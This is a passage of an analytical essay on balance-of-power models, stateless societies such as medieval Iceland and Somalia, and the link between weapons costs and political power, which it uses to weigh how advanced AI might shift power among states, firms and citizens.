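Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose worked out a more exact version in *The Balance of Power* (1989). Suppose three states have 120, 100 and 80 units of resources, 300 in total. Any state or alliance with more than half the total can defeat everyone else and take their resources. No state has more than 150 alone, but any two together do.

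The two larger states threaten to divide up the smallest. Each has to prevent the other from ending the war with more than 150 units, because otherwise it would be the next victim, so neither can hope for more than 150. The smallest state can offer 30 of its units to the largest, which brings the largest to 150 without a war. The largest state then has no reason to attack, because it cannot defeat the other two, who also have 150 between them. They cannot defeat it either. The smallest state survives with 50 units. It could have made a similar offer to the middle state, but it would have had to give up 50 units rather than 30.

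This is almost the opposite of what Waltz expected, since the weak state survives by making the strongest one stronger. In both accounts, though, several independent states remain with no ruler over them.

Such a system can survive even if some of its members do not. Suppose there are four states with 120, 100, 75 and 5 units. Any two of the three larger states together have more than half of the total, so the smallest state can never turn a losing alliance into a winning one. The others don't need it as an ally, and they can divide it up without upsetting the balance among themselves. Poland was much larger than this imaginary state, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all of it by 1795, and the European system of rival powers continued without it.

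Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, later asked whether competition and self-interest alone could keep every state in existence. Their model allows no outside enforcement of agreements, and they conclude that anarchy is stable in at least one possible world, though an abstract one. In that world, a state can divide its resources as finely as it likes, and whoever holds them can use them to overcome opponents, but people in a real province may refuse to work or fight for their new rulers.

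The arrangement also has to last after the payment. A state that has received 30 units might come back for more, and it cannot easily make a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would leave the state worse off. The three-state example doesn't need such a promise, because nobody will help the largest state get past 150. But if that state grows even slightly faster than the other two, it can soon defeat them both without any help.

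### Which conditions AI could change

AI could raise or lower the *decisiveness* of fighting, m. It could raise m by removing the things that, in Hirshleifer's account, let losers keep something. Systems that search satellite images and intercepted messages leave fewer places to hide and give the stronger side better information, and machines do not get tired. A side that finds a flaw in its rival's software may also be able to exploit it in thousands of places at once. But AI could also lower m by helping scattered defenders hide, deceive attackers and repair damage quickly. It will probably raise m more for fighting in the air or on the open sea than for fighting in a crowded city.

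An AI tool that strengthens everyone equally could still upset a balance. Suppose two sides have efforts of 100 and 80, and a tool multiplies both by ten. The ratio formula, with m at 1, gives the stronger side 56 per cent both before and after. The difference formula, with the sensitivity Hirshleifer used in his example, gives it 69 per cent before and more than 99.9 per cent after, because the gap has grown from 20 units to 200. This assumes that a gap of one unit matters as much as it did before, which might not be true if each side also had ten times as much to defend.

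The *speed of reinvestment* is how quickly winnings turn into new fighting strength. Hirshleifer's threshold applies when doubling a party's resources doubles its fighting effort. Conquerors have often gained less than this, because occupied people resist and captured factories need repair. If quadrupling a party's resources only doubled its fighting effort, a balance could survive with m anywhere below 2. AI could weaken this protection. A new owner may be able to use a captured data centre much sooner than it could win over a hostile population, and a firm can spend its profits on more compute straight away.

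Faster reinvestment can help or hurt the stronger side, because it makes rounds of conflict quicker. Quicker rounds give rivals less time to respond if each round enlarges a lead, but they restore the balance sooner if each round shrinks it.

The *number of viable rivals* could fall if only a few firms or states can afford to train frontier models, or rise if open-weight models let many others do nearly as well. In Hirshleifer's model, a larger number is bad because everyone puts more resources into fighting and has less to live on. A very small number looks worse in Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's model, because when only two unequal states remain, the larger one has more than half of the resources and can take the rest. Going from three leading AI powers to two might reduce spending on the rivalry but remove the third party that had made balancing possible.

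AI could lower the *minimum income* a party needs by making food, medicine and administration cheaper, and it could also raise total output. With m at 0.5 and a minimum of 10 units, doubling what the resources can produce increases the number of rivals who can survive from five to ten. But if rivals must keep up with the best AI systems to survive, the cost of those systems becomes part of the minimum. At the original level of output, raising the minimum from 10 units to 15 reduces the number who can survive from five to three.

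Obedient AI agents could also remove the protection that Hausken found in free-riding. A ruler whose forces consisted of such agents would be much closer to the single decision-maker in Hirshleifer's model, for whom a decisiveness above 1 is dangerous.

### Whether a small AI lead grows into dominance

Some people who write about AI expect that the first developer to gain a small lead will end up far ahead of everyone else. They argue that because AI systems can help with AI research, a developer with a better system can build the next one sooner, then use that one to build another. A lead of a few months could then grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination.

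This result requires progress to speed up, because steady growth keeps the ratio between the leader's ability and the follower's constant. Suppose a follower is always three months behind the leader on the same path. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader is always 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower, and if it doubles every month, eight times as capable. So the argument holds only if AI keeps accelerating AI research, at least for a while.

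Progress could stop accelerating because later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones, and a system that can design experiments in a minute may have to wait weeks for computers to run them. New chip factories and power stations take years to build. The follower might also progress faster than the leader did, because copying a method is usually easier than discovering it. The follower can read published research, hire people who worked on the leading system, or steal the system itself. But if the leader keeps its best methods secret and uses its best system only internally, copying becomes harder when it matters most.

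The same lead in AI could give a modest or an overwhelming advantage, depending on how much AI adds to fighting strength and how decisive the fighting is. An army with AI eight times as capable still has the same number of ships and about as much fuel. Suppose that fighting effort rises only with the cube root of AI ability. An eightfold lead in AI then doubles the leader's effort. If m, the decisiveness of the fighting, is 0.5, the leader gets 59 per cent of the prize, and if m is 3, it gets 89 per cent.

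Rivals that fall behind are unlikely to do nothing. Each can put a larger fraction of its resources into the race, as the poorer side does in Hirshleifer's paradox. Several can pool their computing power or refuse to sell the leader the chips and minerals it needs. They might also attack before the lead becomes overwhelming, so a widespread belief that leads compound could cause a war even if the belief were false.

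The early nuclear age gives some reason to doubt that a technical lead is enough to dominate a rival. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In that time it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from taking control of much of Eastern Europe. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the United States had few bombs at first and could use them only by killing enormous numbers of people. A government that could disable an opponent's weapons through its computers, without killing anyone, might be less reluctant to use its advantage.

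Nuclear weapons are also the best reason to think that a country far behind in AI could stay independent. As long as it has missiles that the leading country cannot find or stop, an attempt to conquer it would expose the attacker to enormous damage, whatever the ratio between their economies. This resembles Hirshleifer's difference formula, in which a loser with a refuge keeps something. The missiles would no longer give this protection if AI made hidden submarines and mobile launchers easy to find.

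A leader might also come to control most of the world's resources without conquering anyone, by outgrowing the others. Missiles can protect a country's borders but do little to protect its share of world output. In the example with 120, 100 and 80 units, suppose only the largest state grows. At 10 per cent a year, it takes a little over four years to become stronger than the other two combined. If it doubles every year, it takes seven months. Neither of the others can stop it alone after the first few months, so they would have to agree on a response while it still looked like an ordinary rival.

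## Societies without a state, and why states return

Countries have never had a common ruler, but states now claim almost all inhabited land, so hardly anyone lives outside one. One possible reason is that stateless societies break down from within, because people hire protectors who end up ruling them. Another is that these societies can work well enough until a neighbouring state conquers them. A technology that prevented the internal breakdown might not protect them from conquest.

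### From hired guards to a minimal state

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described how protectors could turn into a government. He was answering anarchists who thought any state must violate somebody's rights, so he tried to show that one could arise without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights.

Robert Nozick starts with people who have rights but no government. They enforce their rights badly, because they judge their own cases too favourably, punish too harshly or are too weak to punish at all. Friends therefore agree to defend one another. Since nobody wants to be on call day and night, some people start selling protection as a business.

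Nozick's next premise is that one agency becomes dominant in each area. Suppose clients of two agencies quarrel and each agency backs its own client. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each usually wins near its own headquarters, clients move or change agencies until there is a border between the two. If they are evenly matched, they accept a common court to avoid constant fighting, which makes them branches of one system. Clients leave a weaker agency because it can't protect them against a stronger one, whereas a car can still serve its owner well when a better one is available. In Hirshleifer's terms, Nozick assumes that fighting between agencies is highly decisive, except over long distances.

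The dominant agency then forbids people who have not joined it to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick thinks anyone may resist an unreliable trial, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to enforce this right against everybody. He argues that the agency owes these outsiders compensation for the ban, and that the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too. An agency that protects everyone in its territory, and lets nobody else use force without its permission, is a minimal state.

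The last two steps can be challenged. The libertarian writer Roy Childs argued in 1977 that a new agency could copy the dominant one's procedures, that Nozick's principles would then give nobody grounds to forbid it, and that competition would start again. The duty to compensate is also a moral claim, and an agency strong enough to disarm outsiders could tax them instead of compensating them. But these objections concern whether the result would be just. Who ends up with power depends mainly on the earlier premise that one agency, or one system of agencies, becomes dominant.

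### Courts by contract

The economist David Friedman expects many private protection agencies to survive side by side. In his *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), an agency tracks down the burglar who robbed its client and discovers that he has an agency too. The two could fight or negotiate, but Friedman thinks they would more likely have already signed a contract naming a private court for all such disputes. Fighting is expensive, and agencies that expect to meet again have good reason to avoid it.

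The courts would sell their rules to the agencies, and different pairs of agencies could choose different rules. A religious sect that forbids oaths could have its agency negotiate a procedure without them. Friedman expects these rules to become fairly efficient. If a change would benefit one agency's clients by 3 million and cost the other's 2 million, the gainers can pay the losers to accept it. But two agencies have no reason to consider people outside their deal, who include most of those who benefit from new inventions. Friedman therefore concludes that such a society might give little or no protection to intellectual property.

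Force still affects the terms two agencies agree on, because either can refuse every court the other proposes. The starting point for bargaining therefore depends on how much each has to fear from a fight. Friedman thinks this matters less over time because agencies would prefer their existing terms to endless renegotiation, just as national borders do not move half a mile whenever one country becomes a little richer. But countries have redrawn borders suddenly after large shifts in power, which suggests that a large shift in power between agencies could also change their terms abruptly.

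Friedman is less confident about foreign armies, which are not bound by contracts between local agencies. According to a review on the economics site Econlib, he grants in a chapter called "National Defense: The Hard Problem" that anarchists, himself included, do not yet have a good solution.

### Could the courts become a cartel?

Friedman's fellow economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that, even without an invader, the cooperation that lets protection agencies keep the peace would also let them bring government back. Each agency needs its competitors to recognise it, because its protection is worth little if they ignore its decisions. A supermarket doesn't need this recognition, since its shoppers don't care whether it is on good terms with its rivals. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, compares the agencies' position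 to that of banks, which can hardly issue credit cards without joining a network such as Visa.

Cartels usually fail because members secretly cut prices or newcomers undercut them. A network of protection agencies could refuse to deal with newcomers or with members that cut prices. Once it had shut out its competitors, it could divide the land into exclusive territories and collect taxes.

Friedman replied to this in *Law as a Private Good* (1994), and Cowen answered him in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*. Friedman thought that violent agencies would lose their customers and go out of business without any organised punishment. Cowen said that, unless other agencies acted against it, an agency might attract plenty of customers by promising never to hand over the guilty ones. Friedman also expected there to be too many agencies for collusion to work. Cowen replied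 that there are already a great many police forces and local governments, and they do not compete for customers. He thinks the relevant number is how many courts can make final decisions. If there were still many such courts, the result would be many small governments, "the Swiss confederacy" rather than "a united Europe".

Bryan Caplan replied that some boycotts serve each member's own interest and others do not. *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham 2003) developed this into a distinction between cooperation that is self-enforcing and cooperation that is not. Suppose twenty agencies serve a city, and any two that refuse to settle their disputes with each other each lose 5 units a year. An agency boycotted by the other nineteen loses 95 units, while each of the nineteen loses only 5. If the boycotted agency protects murderers, the others have their own reasons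 to avoid it. If it merely charges low prices, each of the nineteen would save 5 units by quietly settling its disputes with that agency.

In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) accept that collusion needs more organisation than arbitration, but think the gap is small. A network that arbitrates must already decide who belongs to it, who the judges are and what happens to members who ignore a ruling, so it can also expel anyone who makes peace with the cheap newcomer. In the example, making peace would save an agency 5 units, but a boycott by the eighteen remaining members would cost it 90. The network can also stop hiring judges who take the newcomer's cases, which makes secret deals easier to detect. Members may not even want to cheat, because an agency that gives way to a newcomer could lose clients to one that doesn't.

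Both sides cite real networks as evidence. Caplan and Stringham cite case studies of how networks behaved before and after laws against monopolies and cartels. Cowen and Sutter cite the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which American colleges founded in the early 1900s to make football less violent and which later held down players' pay. These examples are of limited use because they all come from societies where a state stopped members from attacking one another.

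Caplan gives better reasons to think that this particular network would be weak. Most crime is local, so an agency in Los Angeles would rarely need an agreement with one in Boston. Agencies would also earn money from guarding buildings and patrolling streets, which they could keep doing if they were expelled from the network. His argument works well against a national monopoly but less well against a local one, which may matter more to a client who cannot easily move.

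The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agrees with Caplan that the network effects may be weak but still considers collusion a serious concern. As a compromise, he proposes private law under antitrust regulation. Someone would have to enforce those rules on the agencies, so this would no longer be anarchy.

### Iceland: three centuries without a king

Friedman studied medieval Iceland as a real example of private enforcement. From about 930, an annual assembly called the Althing made laws and held courts, but the country had no king, army or police. Each free farmer followed a chieftain and could switch to another. A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell.

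A man who won a case had to enforce the judgment himself, with help from his relatives and chieftain. If the loser refused to pay, the court could declare him an outlaw, and anyone could kill him without penalty. A victim too weak to pursue a claim could transfer it to someone stronger, who then had his own reason to collect. Attacking a poor man was therefore risky even without police.

The system lasted for about three centuries. By the early 1200s a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies and begun fighting one another. The Norwegian king had been recruiting chieftains as his followers, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule. In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), Friedman estimated that, despite the civil war, the average rate of killing over the system's last fifty or so years was roughly the same as the United States murder rate when he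 was writing.

Iceland gives some support to each side. Competing protectors kept order for about ten generations, longer than many states have lasted, and then consolidated much as Nozick and Cowen would expect. One possible cause is that the law limited the number of chieftaincies, a barrier to newcomers like the one Cowen describes. A farmer who disliked all the existing chieftains could not turn to a new one. Another is the church tax introduced in the 1090s, part of which went to chieftains who owned churches, whether or not farmers thought they were good protectors.

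### Somalia: better than which government?

Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991, and for the next fifteen years no one controlled the whole country. The economist Peter Leeson had already argued, in *Contracts Without Government*, that people can punish cheats by boycotting them or ruining their reputations. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), he compared 18 measures of welfare in Somalia before and after the collapse. Fourteen improved, one stayed the same and three got worse. These are some of his figures:

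| Measure | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 2 | 15 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 13% | 7.5% |

The comparison makes anarchy look better than it should. The earlier period covers the last years of Siad Barre's dictatorship, whose forces bombed the northern city of Hargeisa in 1988. The later period leaves out the war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed hundreds of thousands of people. During the later period, telephones were spreading all over Africa, foreign agencies were paying for vaccines, and Somalis abroad were sending money home. The figures also include Somaliland, which declared independence in 1991 and built its own working government.

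Benjamin Powell, Ryan Ford and Alex Nowrasteh (2008) compared Somalia with other African countries and found that its relative position had improved on many measures. Their method removes trends common to the whole continent, but not the effects of Somalia's terrible starting point or of Somaliland's government. Leeson concludes only that a government that preys on its people badly enough can be worse than none.

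Clans provided much of the order. Elders settled disputes under customary law, and groups of relatives were jointly responsible for paying compensation, so each man's relatives had a reason to restrain him. In Mogadishu, local Islamic courts with their own militias became popular partly because they reduced robbery. The courts then united, and in 2006 they drove the warlords out of the capital. This was close to Cowen's prediction, since a network of courts had become something like a government. Their rule ended that December, when Ethiopia invaded to support a rival government that other countries recognised.

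### The hills of Southeast Asia

A third way to live without a state is to move somewhere that states cannot control. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott studied the highlands that stretch from Vietnam to north-east India, where about 100 million people now live. He argued that the ancestors of many hill peoples had fled valley kingdoms that taxed, conscripted or enslaved them. In his view, these peoples were not primitive tribes that civilisation had yet to reach.

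Distance and steep ground protected the hill peoples of Southeast Asia from states, and so, according to James C. Scott, did the way they lived. A rice field ripens all at once, so a tax collector knows when to arrive. Cassava can stay underground for a year or more, and an army has to dig it up root by root. People who moved their fields often and had no permanent chiefs gave a king little to seize and nobody to negotiate with. Critics such as the historian Victor Lieberman object that the environment may explain hill farming better than flight from states does. Hill peoples also traded with the valleys and sometimes raided them for slaves, so escaping a state did not make everyone free.

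Scott thinks his account stops applying after about 1950. Roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach places that had once been weeks away and settle lowlanders there. Governments could do this even where hill societies were working well.

In Iceland, Mogadishu and the hills, a neighbouring state helped to end the stateless order. Protection also became concentrated from within in Iceland and Mogadishu, while in the hills the pressure came mainly from outside. Cowen and Sutter treat the existence of governments everywhere as evidence that anarchy tends to produce them, but it is equally good evidence that states spread by conquest. The three cases show both processes.

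### The narrow corridor

How much power ordinary people keep depends on more than whether they have a state. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the coalition model, and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a balance, which they picture as a corridor, between the power of the state and the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and make the state answer to them. A state much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan", after Hobbes's name for the state. If society is much stronger, the Leviathan is "absent" and cannot protect people from one another.

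The state and society both have to keep growing stronger to stay in the corridor. A state that becomes able to collect more taxes needs stronger courts, newspapers and unions to watch it, and those groups then demand more from the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that the corridor is narrow because each side keeps trying to gain power over the other, the right balance depends on a country's history, and new technology can strengthen one side before the other has adapted.

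The theory describes past events better than it predicts future ones. Nobody can measure society's power directly, so after any democracy collapses, one can say that society must have been too weak. But the theory does show why the combined power of state and society is a poor guide to liberty. AI that strengthened citizens and officials equally could leave a country inside the corridor, while a smaller gain for only one side could push it out.

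### Why Hammond thinks AI could bring anarchy back

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond explains why he expects AI to strengthen private groups faster than governments can adapt. He was an anarchist as a teenager but came to think that an anarchic world would soon turn back into a world of states. He attributes this to transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, reaching agreements and enforcing them. When these are high, a firm makes things itself instead of buying them, and Hammond thinks governments grow for similar reasons. Small independent jurisdictions would struggle to organise a common defence by contract, so they would either merge or fall to others that had already merged.

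This fits the rise of European nation-states and the end of Iceland's independence, but it does not always hold. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, and many of the newer members are small. Hammond allows for this, noting that a government can also grow beyond its best size and break up, as the Soviet Union did. Small countries also benefit from alliances and from a general rule against conquest, which larger states uphold when it suits them. We can therefore infer little from their survival about how they would do in a world without large states.

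Hammond's next premise is that AI will change these costs for everybody. An earlier Foundation for American Innovation essay in the series describes a world where cheap glasses suddenly let anyone see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, line their walls with lead, or create an authority that could inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement not to use the glasses would fail because each person would gain by breaking it. Hammond thinks AI resembles the glasses because it extracts information from things that used to reveal little, such as a person's walk or the sound of typing.

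Hammond's best evidence about the effects of easier monitoring points towards larger governments. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, when railways and the telegraph reached different places at different times. As it became easier for politicians in Washington to monitor distant officials, the federal bureaucracy grew. If AI makes monitoring easier still, the same mechanism should help the state. Hammond recognises this, so his prediction that liberal governments will weaken depends instead on who adopts the technology first.

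### Do governments adopt AI more slowly?

Hammond asserts that AI spreads much faster through the private sector than through government, but gives no figures. There is good reason to expect a gap, since a company can buy a new tool this month, while an agency may have to deal with procurement rules, old computer systems, unions and lawsuits. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI model identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. But the department had no clear process for acting on the model's warnings, and it responded slowly and inconsistently.

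Other evidence suggests that the gap is not fixed. Bullock and colleagues report that the US government's list of its own AI uses had more than 1,000 entries, although most processed data or advised officials, and none was an agent carrying out varied tasks by itself. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, later found that the number of reported uses at eleven agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. In these counts, a chatbot has the same weight as a system that screens every tax return. The counts are evidence that agencies can adopt AI quickly, but without a matching count for private firms, they don't show that agencies are keeping up with those firms.

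Average rates of AI adoption in government and business may also be the wrong comparison. To stay in power, a government needs police, soldiers and tax collectors who can outmatch its challengers, and these services may get new tools well before the rest of the civil service. The challengers are also unlikely to adopt AI at the pace of an average firm, since a small criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may take years.

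Hammond adds that constitutions will restrain liberal governments even when they have the technology. If AI made lie detection almost perfect, the American Fifth Amendment would still protect a suspect from having to incriminate himself, but an employer might secretly analyse a recording of his face. This limit is real but incomplete, because governments can get some of the information that private companies collect. American agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers. Even so, a government that depends on private companies may have to bargain for abilities it once had itself.

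### From private cities back to states

If governments do fall behind, Hammond expects private organisations to take over many of their functions. In a later essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, he calls this path "techno-feudalism" and gives a timeline for it. In his timeline, AI accountants make taxes harder to collect in the 2030s, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and people turn to private arbitration. Neighbourhoods buy drones and run their own facial recognition. After 2040, many cities become something like company towns, with checkpoints that scan every vehicle. People who cannot afford private security seldom leave these towns except to travel to other secure areas. Hammond presents the dates as informed speculation, and the timeline is best read as an illustration of how private organisations could take over government functions.

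He uses ride-hailing as a small example of the change. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and ratings on private platforms took over part of the job that licences had done. But a passenger whose driver attacks her still calls the police, and Uber still relies on public courts to enforce its contracts. The example shows that private companies can regulate quality under a state's protection, which is much easier than providing the protection.

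Private cities would also face Cowen's problem, that the cooperation needed to settle disputes also makes collusion easier. AI could make Friedman's contracts cheaper by comparing evidence and settling disputes in an afternoon. The same systems could also detect which members of a network had secretly made peace with a newcomer, and Caplan considered the cost of such monitoring one of the main obstacles to collusion. A resident could still leave an oppressive city, but only if another would let her in and she could travel there safely.

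In Hammond's own forecast, anarchy does not last, because strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours, as his argument about small jurisdictions would predict. High-tech anarchy could last only if, besides agreements becoming cheaper, small jurisdictions could defend themselves against large ones or were so hard to find and tax that conquering them was not worthwhile. Hammond imagines a society that officials struggle to understand, "as if hidden behind digital hills". Scott's hill peoples had this kind of protection for centuries, until governments got better technology.

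### The clampdown and the hollow state

Hammond thinks governments that see AI as a threat to their authority will be tempted to impose totalitarian controls. He points to China, where regulators proposed in 2023 that services like ChatGPT verify their users and pass security reviews. In democracies, a few attacks might prompt new controls. He recalls that the September 2001 attacks led to surveillance and airport checks that remained long after the fear had faded. The German interior minister's call for more facial recognition after the Berlin blackout was a milder reaction of the same kind.

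Bullock and colleagues examine both dangers in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that do at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. A state could become despotic through efficient enforcement as well as through fear. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. For example, drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police usually ignore it. When Tesla's driving software did the same, regulators could see every instance, and in 2022 the company had to recall the software. If AI made everyone's behaviour this visible, rules that nobody had expected to be fully enforced could become oppressive without any new law.

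AI could also centralise power inside the government. Many officials now use some judgement when they apply a rule, which lets them resist an unjust order or make an exception. If one AI system took over these decisions, the few people who controlled it could change how the whole state behaved.

An absent state could instead arise if private groups used AI to create false identities and financial structures too complicated for officials to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their owners could also produce more activity than a government could monitor, even if nobody was trying to hide. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between those trying to monitor activity and those trying to conceal it. Electronic payments have already made ordinary transactions easier to trace, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options.

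The paper recommends keeping humans in charge of important government decisions, using technology that protects privacy, and giving citizens better ways to take part in politics. These measures are meant to strengthen state and society together, as the corridor requires. But the paper does not estimate how likely either failure is, and a measure that guards against one can contribute to the other. Strong encryption, for example, protects dissidents from a despotic state but also protects gangs from a weak one.

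The two failures can also occur together. A government may fail to collect taxes from people with good AI accountants and still watch the poor closely. It may also lose control of some regions while tightening its hold on the capital. A national average of state power would poorly describe the situation of people in either place.

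## Cheap weapons, costly weapons and access to the strongest AI

Governments reached the hills of Southeast Asia with roads, aircraft and telephones that hill farmers could not afford. Several twentieth-century writers thought such differences explained much of political history. In their view, ordinary people have power when they can afford the best weapons and lose it when only governments can. Advanced AI is hard to place in this scheme because a frontier model is very expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to query.

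### Orwell's rule and Quigley's tests

The best-known version of the idea is in the novelist George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. But he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

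Orwell therefore thought the most urgent question about the atomic bomb was how hard it was to make. According to an earlier rumour, a lone lunatic in a laboratory might soon be able to blow up civilisation. If that had been true, he wrote, small states would have become the equals of great ones, and the state would have lost much of its power over the individual. But the bomb needed an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage, so he expected it to strengthen the states that were already strongest.

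The historian Carroll Quigley (1983), in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, defined "cheap" and "simple" more exactly. He called a weapon "amateur" if an ordinary man could buy it with no more than a year's savings and learn to use it in weeks or months, and "specialist" if it was expensive and hard to use. Around 1880, an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than a hundred dollars, and Quigley thought no government had anything better. Around 1100, the best weapons in Europe were the knight and the castle, which fewer than one man in a hundred could afford. Quigley expected societies to tend towards majority rule when the best weapons were amateur and towards authoritarian government when they were specialist.

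He also distinguishes weapons that favour attack from weapons that favour defence, a difference that mainly affects how large states become. Where defence is stronger, people can keep refusing orders, so large territories break up into small ones. Castles are expensive but good for defence, so Europe around 1100 had many small lordships, and the peasants inside them had almost no power. A technology can spread power among lords without giving any to ordinary people, much as Hammond's private cities might.

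### Muskets, tanks, bombs and drones

Muskets only partly fit the rule. Orwell credits them with the success of the American and French revolutions, but the armies of Frederick the Great and Catherine the Great also carried muskets, and Prussia and Russia remained absolute monarchies. Quigley's golden age also contains a counterexample. In 1875 and 1876, armed white groups used violence to take over the state governments of Mississippi and South Carolina, where most people were Black, although rifles cost no more there than elsewhere. Cheap weapons make resistance possible, but someone still has to organise their owners. In these two states, the price of rifles mattered less than which side was better organised and whether the federal government would step in.

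Tanks are expensive, and governments have used them against crowds many times, but they need crews. When Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow in August 1991 to support a coup, some crews changed sides, nobody stormed the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The atomic bomb is the case Orwell cared about most. He predicted that two or three giant states would own it, tacitly agree not to use it on one another, and live in what he called a permanent state of "cold war". The United States and the Soviet Union did avoid fighting each other directly. But Orwell was wrong that the outlook for subject peoples would become even more hopeless, as most European colonies were independent within thirty years. He also underestimated how many states would get the bomb. Nine now have it, including North Korea, which is poor, but no private group has built one.

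Quigley offers two reasons why a country with the strongest weapon in the world, the nuclear bomb, might still fail to hold a colony. First, an attacker usually wins by breaking up the other side's organisation. Bombing could do that to an industrial country, but the Viet Cong were so dispersed that American forces killed many of them without disrupting their organisation. Second, weapons that kill at a distance are poor at making people obey. A policeman can force a prisoner into a van with a baton because he can use it for anything from a tap to a knockout blow, whereas with a hand grenade he could only kill the prisoner or threaten to. A nuclear bomb has the same limitation on a much larger scale, so a government can't use it to collect taxes.

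Cheap drones pass both of Quigley's tests for an amateur weapon. In Ukraine, a small attack drone that the pilot steers through a camera costs about 500 dollars, takes weeks to learn and can disable a tank worth several million. But individuals did not gain power from the war, because using drones on a scale that decides a war is expensive. Ukraine and Russia use them by the million, which takes factories, imported parts and organised crews.

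Myanmar illustrates Orwell's condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it. In late 2023, rebel groups used drones to drop explosives on army outposts and captured a lot of territory. The army, which had more money, then acquired large numbers of drones and jammers of its own, and by 2025 it was retaking towns. Conscription and Chinese pressure on some of the rebels also helped the army recover.

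### How many people a ruler needs

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that military organisation shapes society mainly by determining who can use violence, according to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), which summarises his 1954 book. His best-known measure is the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a country uses for war. A ruler who needs a tenth of the people to fight has to keep more of them content than one who needs a hundredth, so Andreski expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal. He made an exception for societies where the people with weapons can easily suppress everyone else.

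This mechanism differs from Orwell's, and the two can have opposite effects. For example, a country may fight with very expensive weapons and still need millions of people to carry, supply and operate them.

That is roughly what happened between 1859 and 1970, according to *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), which measured the armies of thirteen great powers over four centuries. The paper attributes the pattern mainly to transport. Before railways, an army had to live off the land it marched through, and an army of a million men would soon have starved. Trains could carry food and ammunition to millions. Later, satellites, lasers and guided missiles let a country strike from far away with fewer soldiers.

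These are their averages for years in which a great power was at war:

| Century | Size of the armed forces | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The researchers looked for sudden changes in the share of the population under arms at three dates. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, the share was about 2 percentage points higher. After 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles arrived, it fell by about the same amount. They found no significant change after 1789, although many historians say the French Revolution created the mass army by inspiring whole nations to fight. Universal conscription also mostly came later. Until 1872, a rich Frenchman could legally pay someone to serve in his place.

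The evidence for railways is stronger than the evidence for missiles. Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments expecting war took control of railways but did not generally build more of them, so armies were probably not the reason railways were built. They have no similar evidence for missiles, and few great-power wars after 1970 to study. Leaving out both world wars also changes their results considerably.

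Railways were as costly and complex as any technology of their time, so Orwell's rule would predict that they led to despotism. Instead, they made rulers depend on more of their people, and some countries granted universal suffrage during or just after the First World War. The study finds that democracies mobilised a larger share of their populations, but Stalin's Soviet Union also mobilised enormous numbers of people without giving them any say. The number of people a ruler needs seems to matter when those people can refuse.

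A fall in the price of weapons can even favour the ruler. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) found that 29 repressive military technologies spread from Western Europe and the United States to other countries faster than economic development did, and that this held back democracy across all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. One of the researchers explains in the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* that weapons have become more cost-efficient, so even poor authoritarian governments can have very strong means of repression. The effect depends on whether the price falls far enough for the ruler's opponents to buy the weapons too. An armoured car that a poor state can now afford still costs far more than a farmer there has saved.

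### Is AI a musket or a tank?

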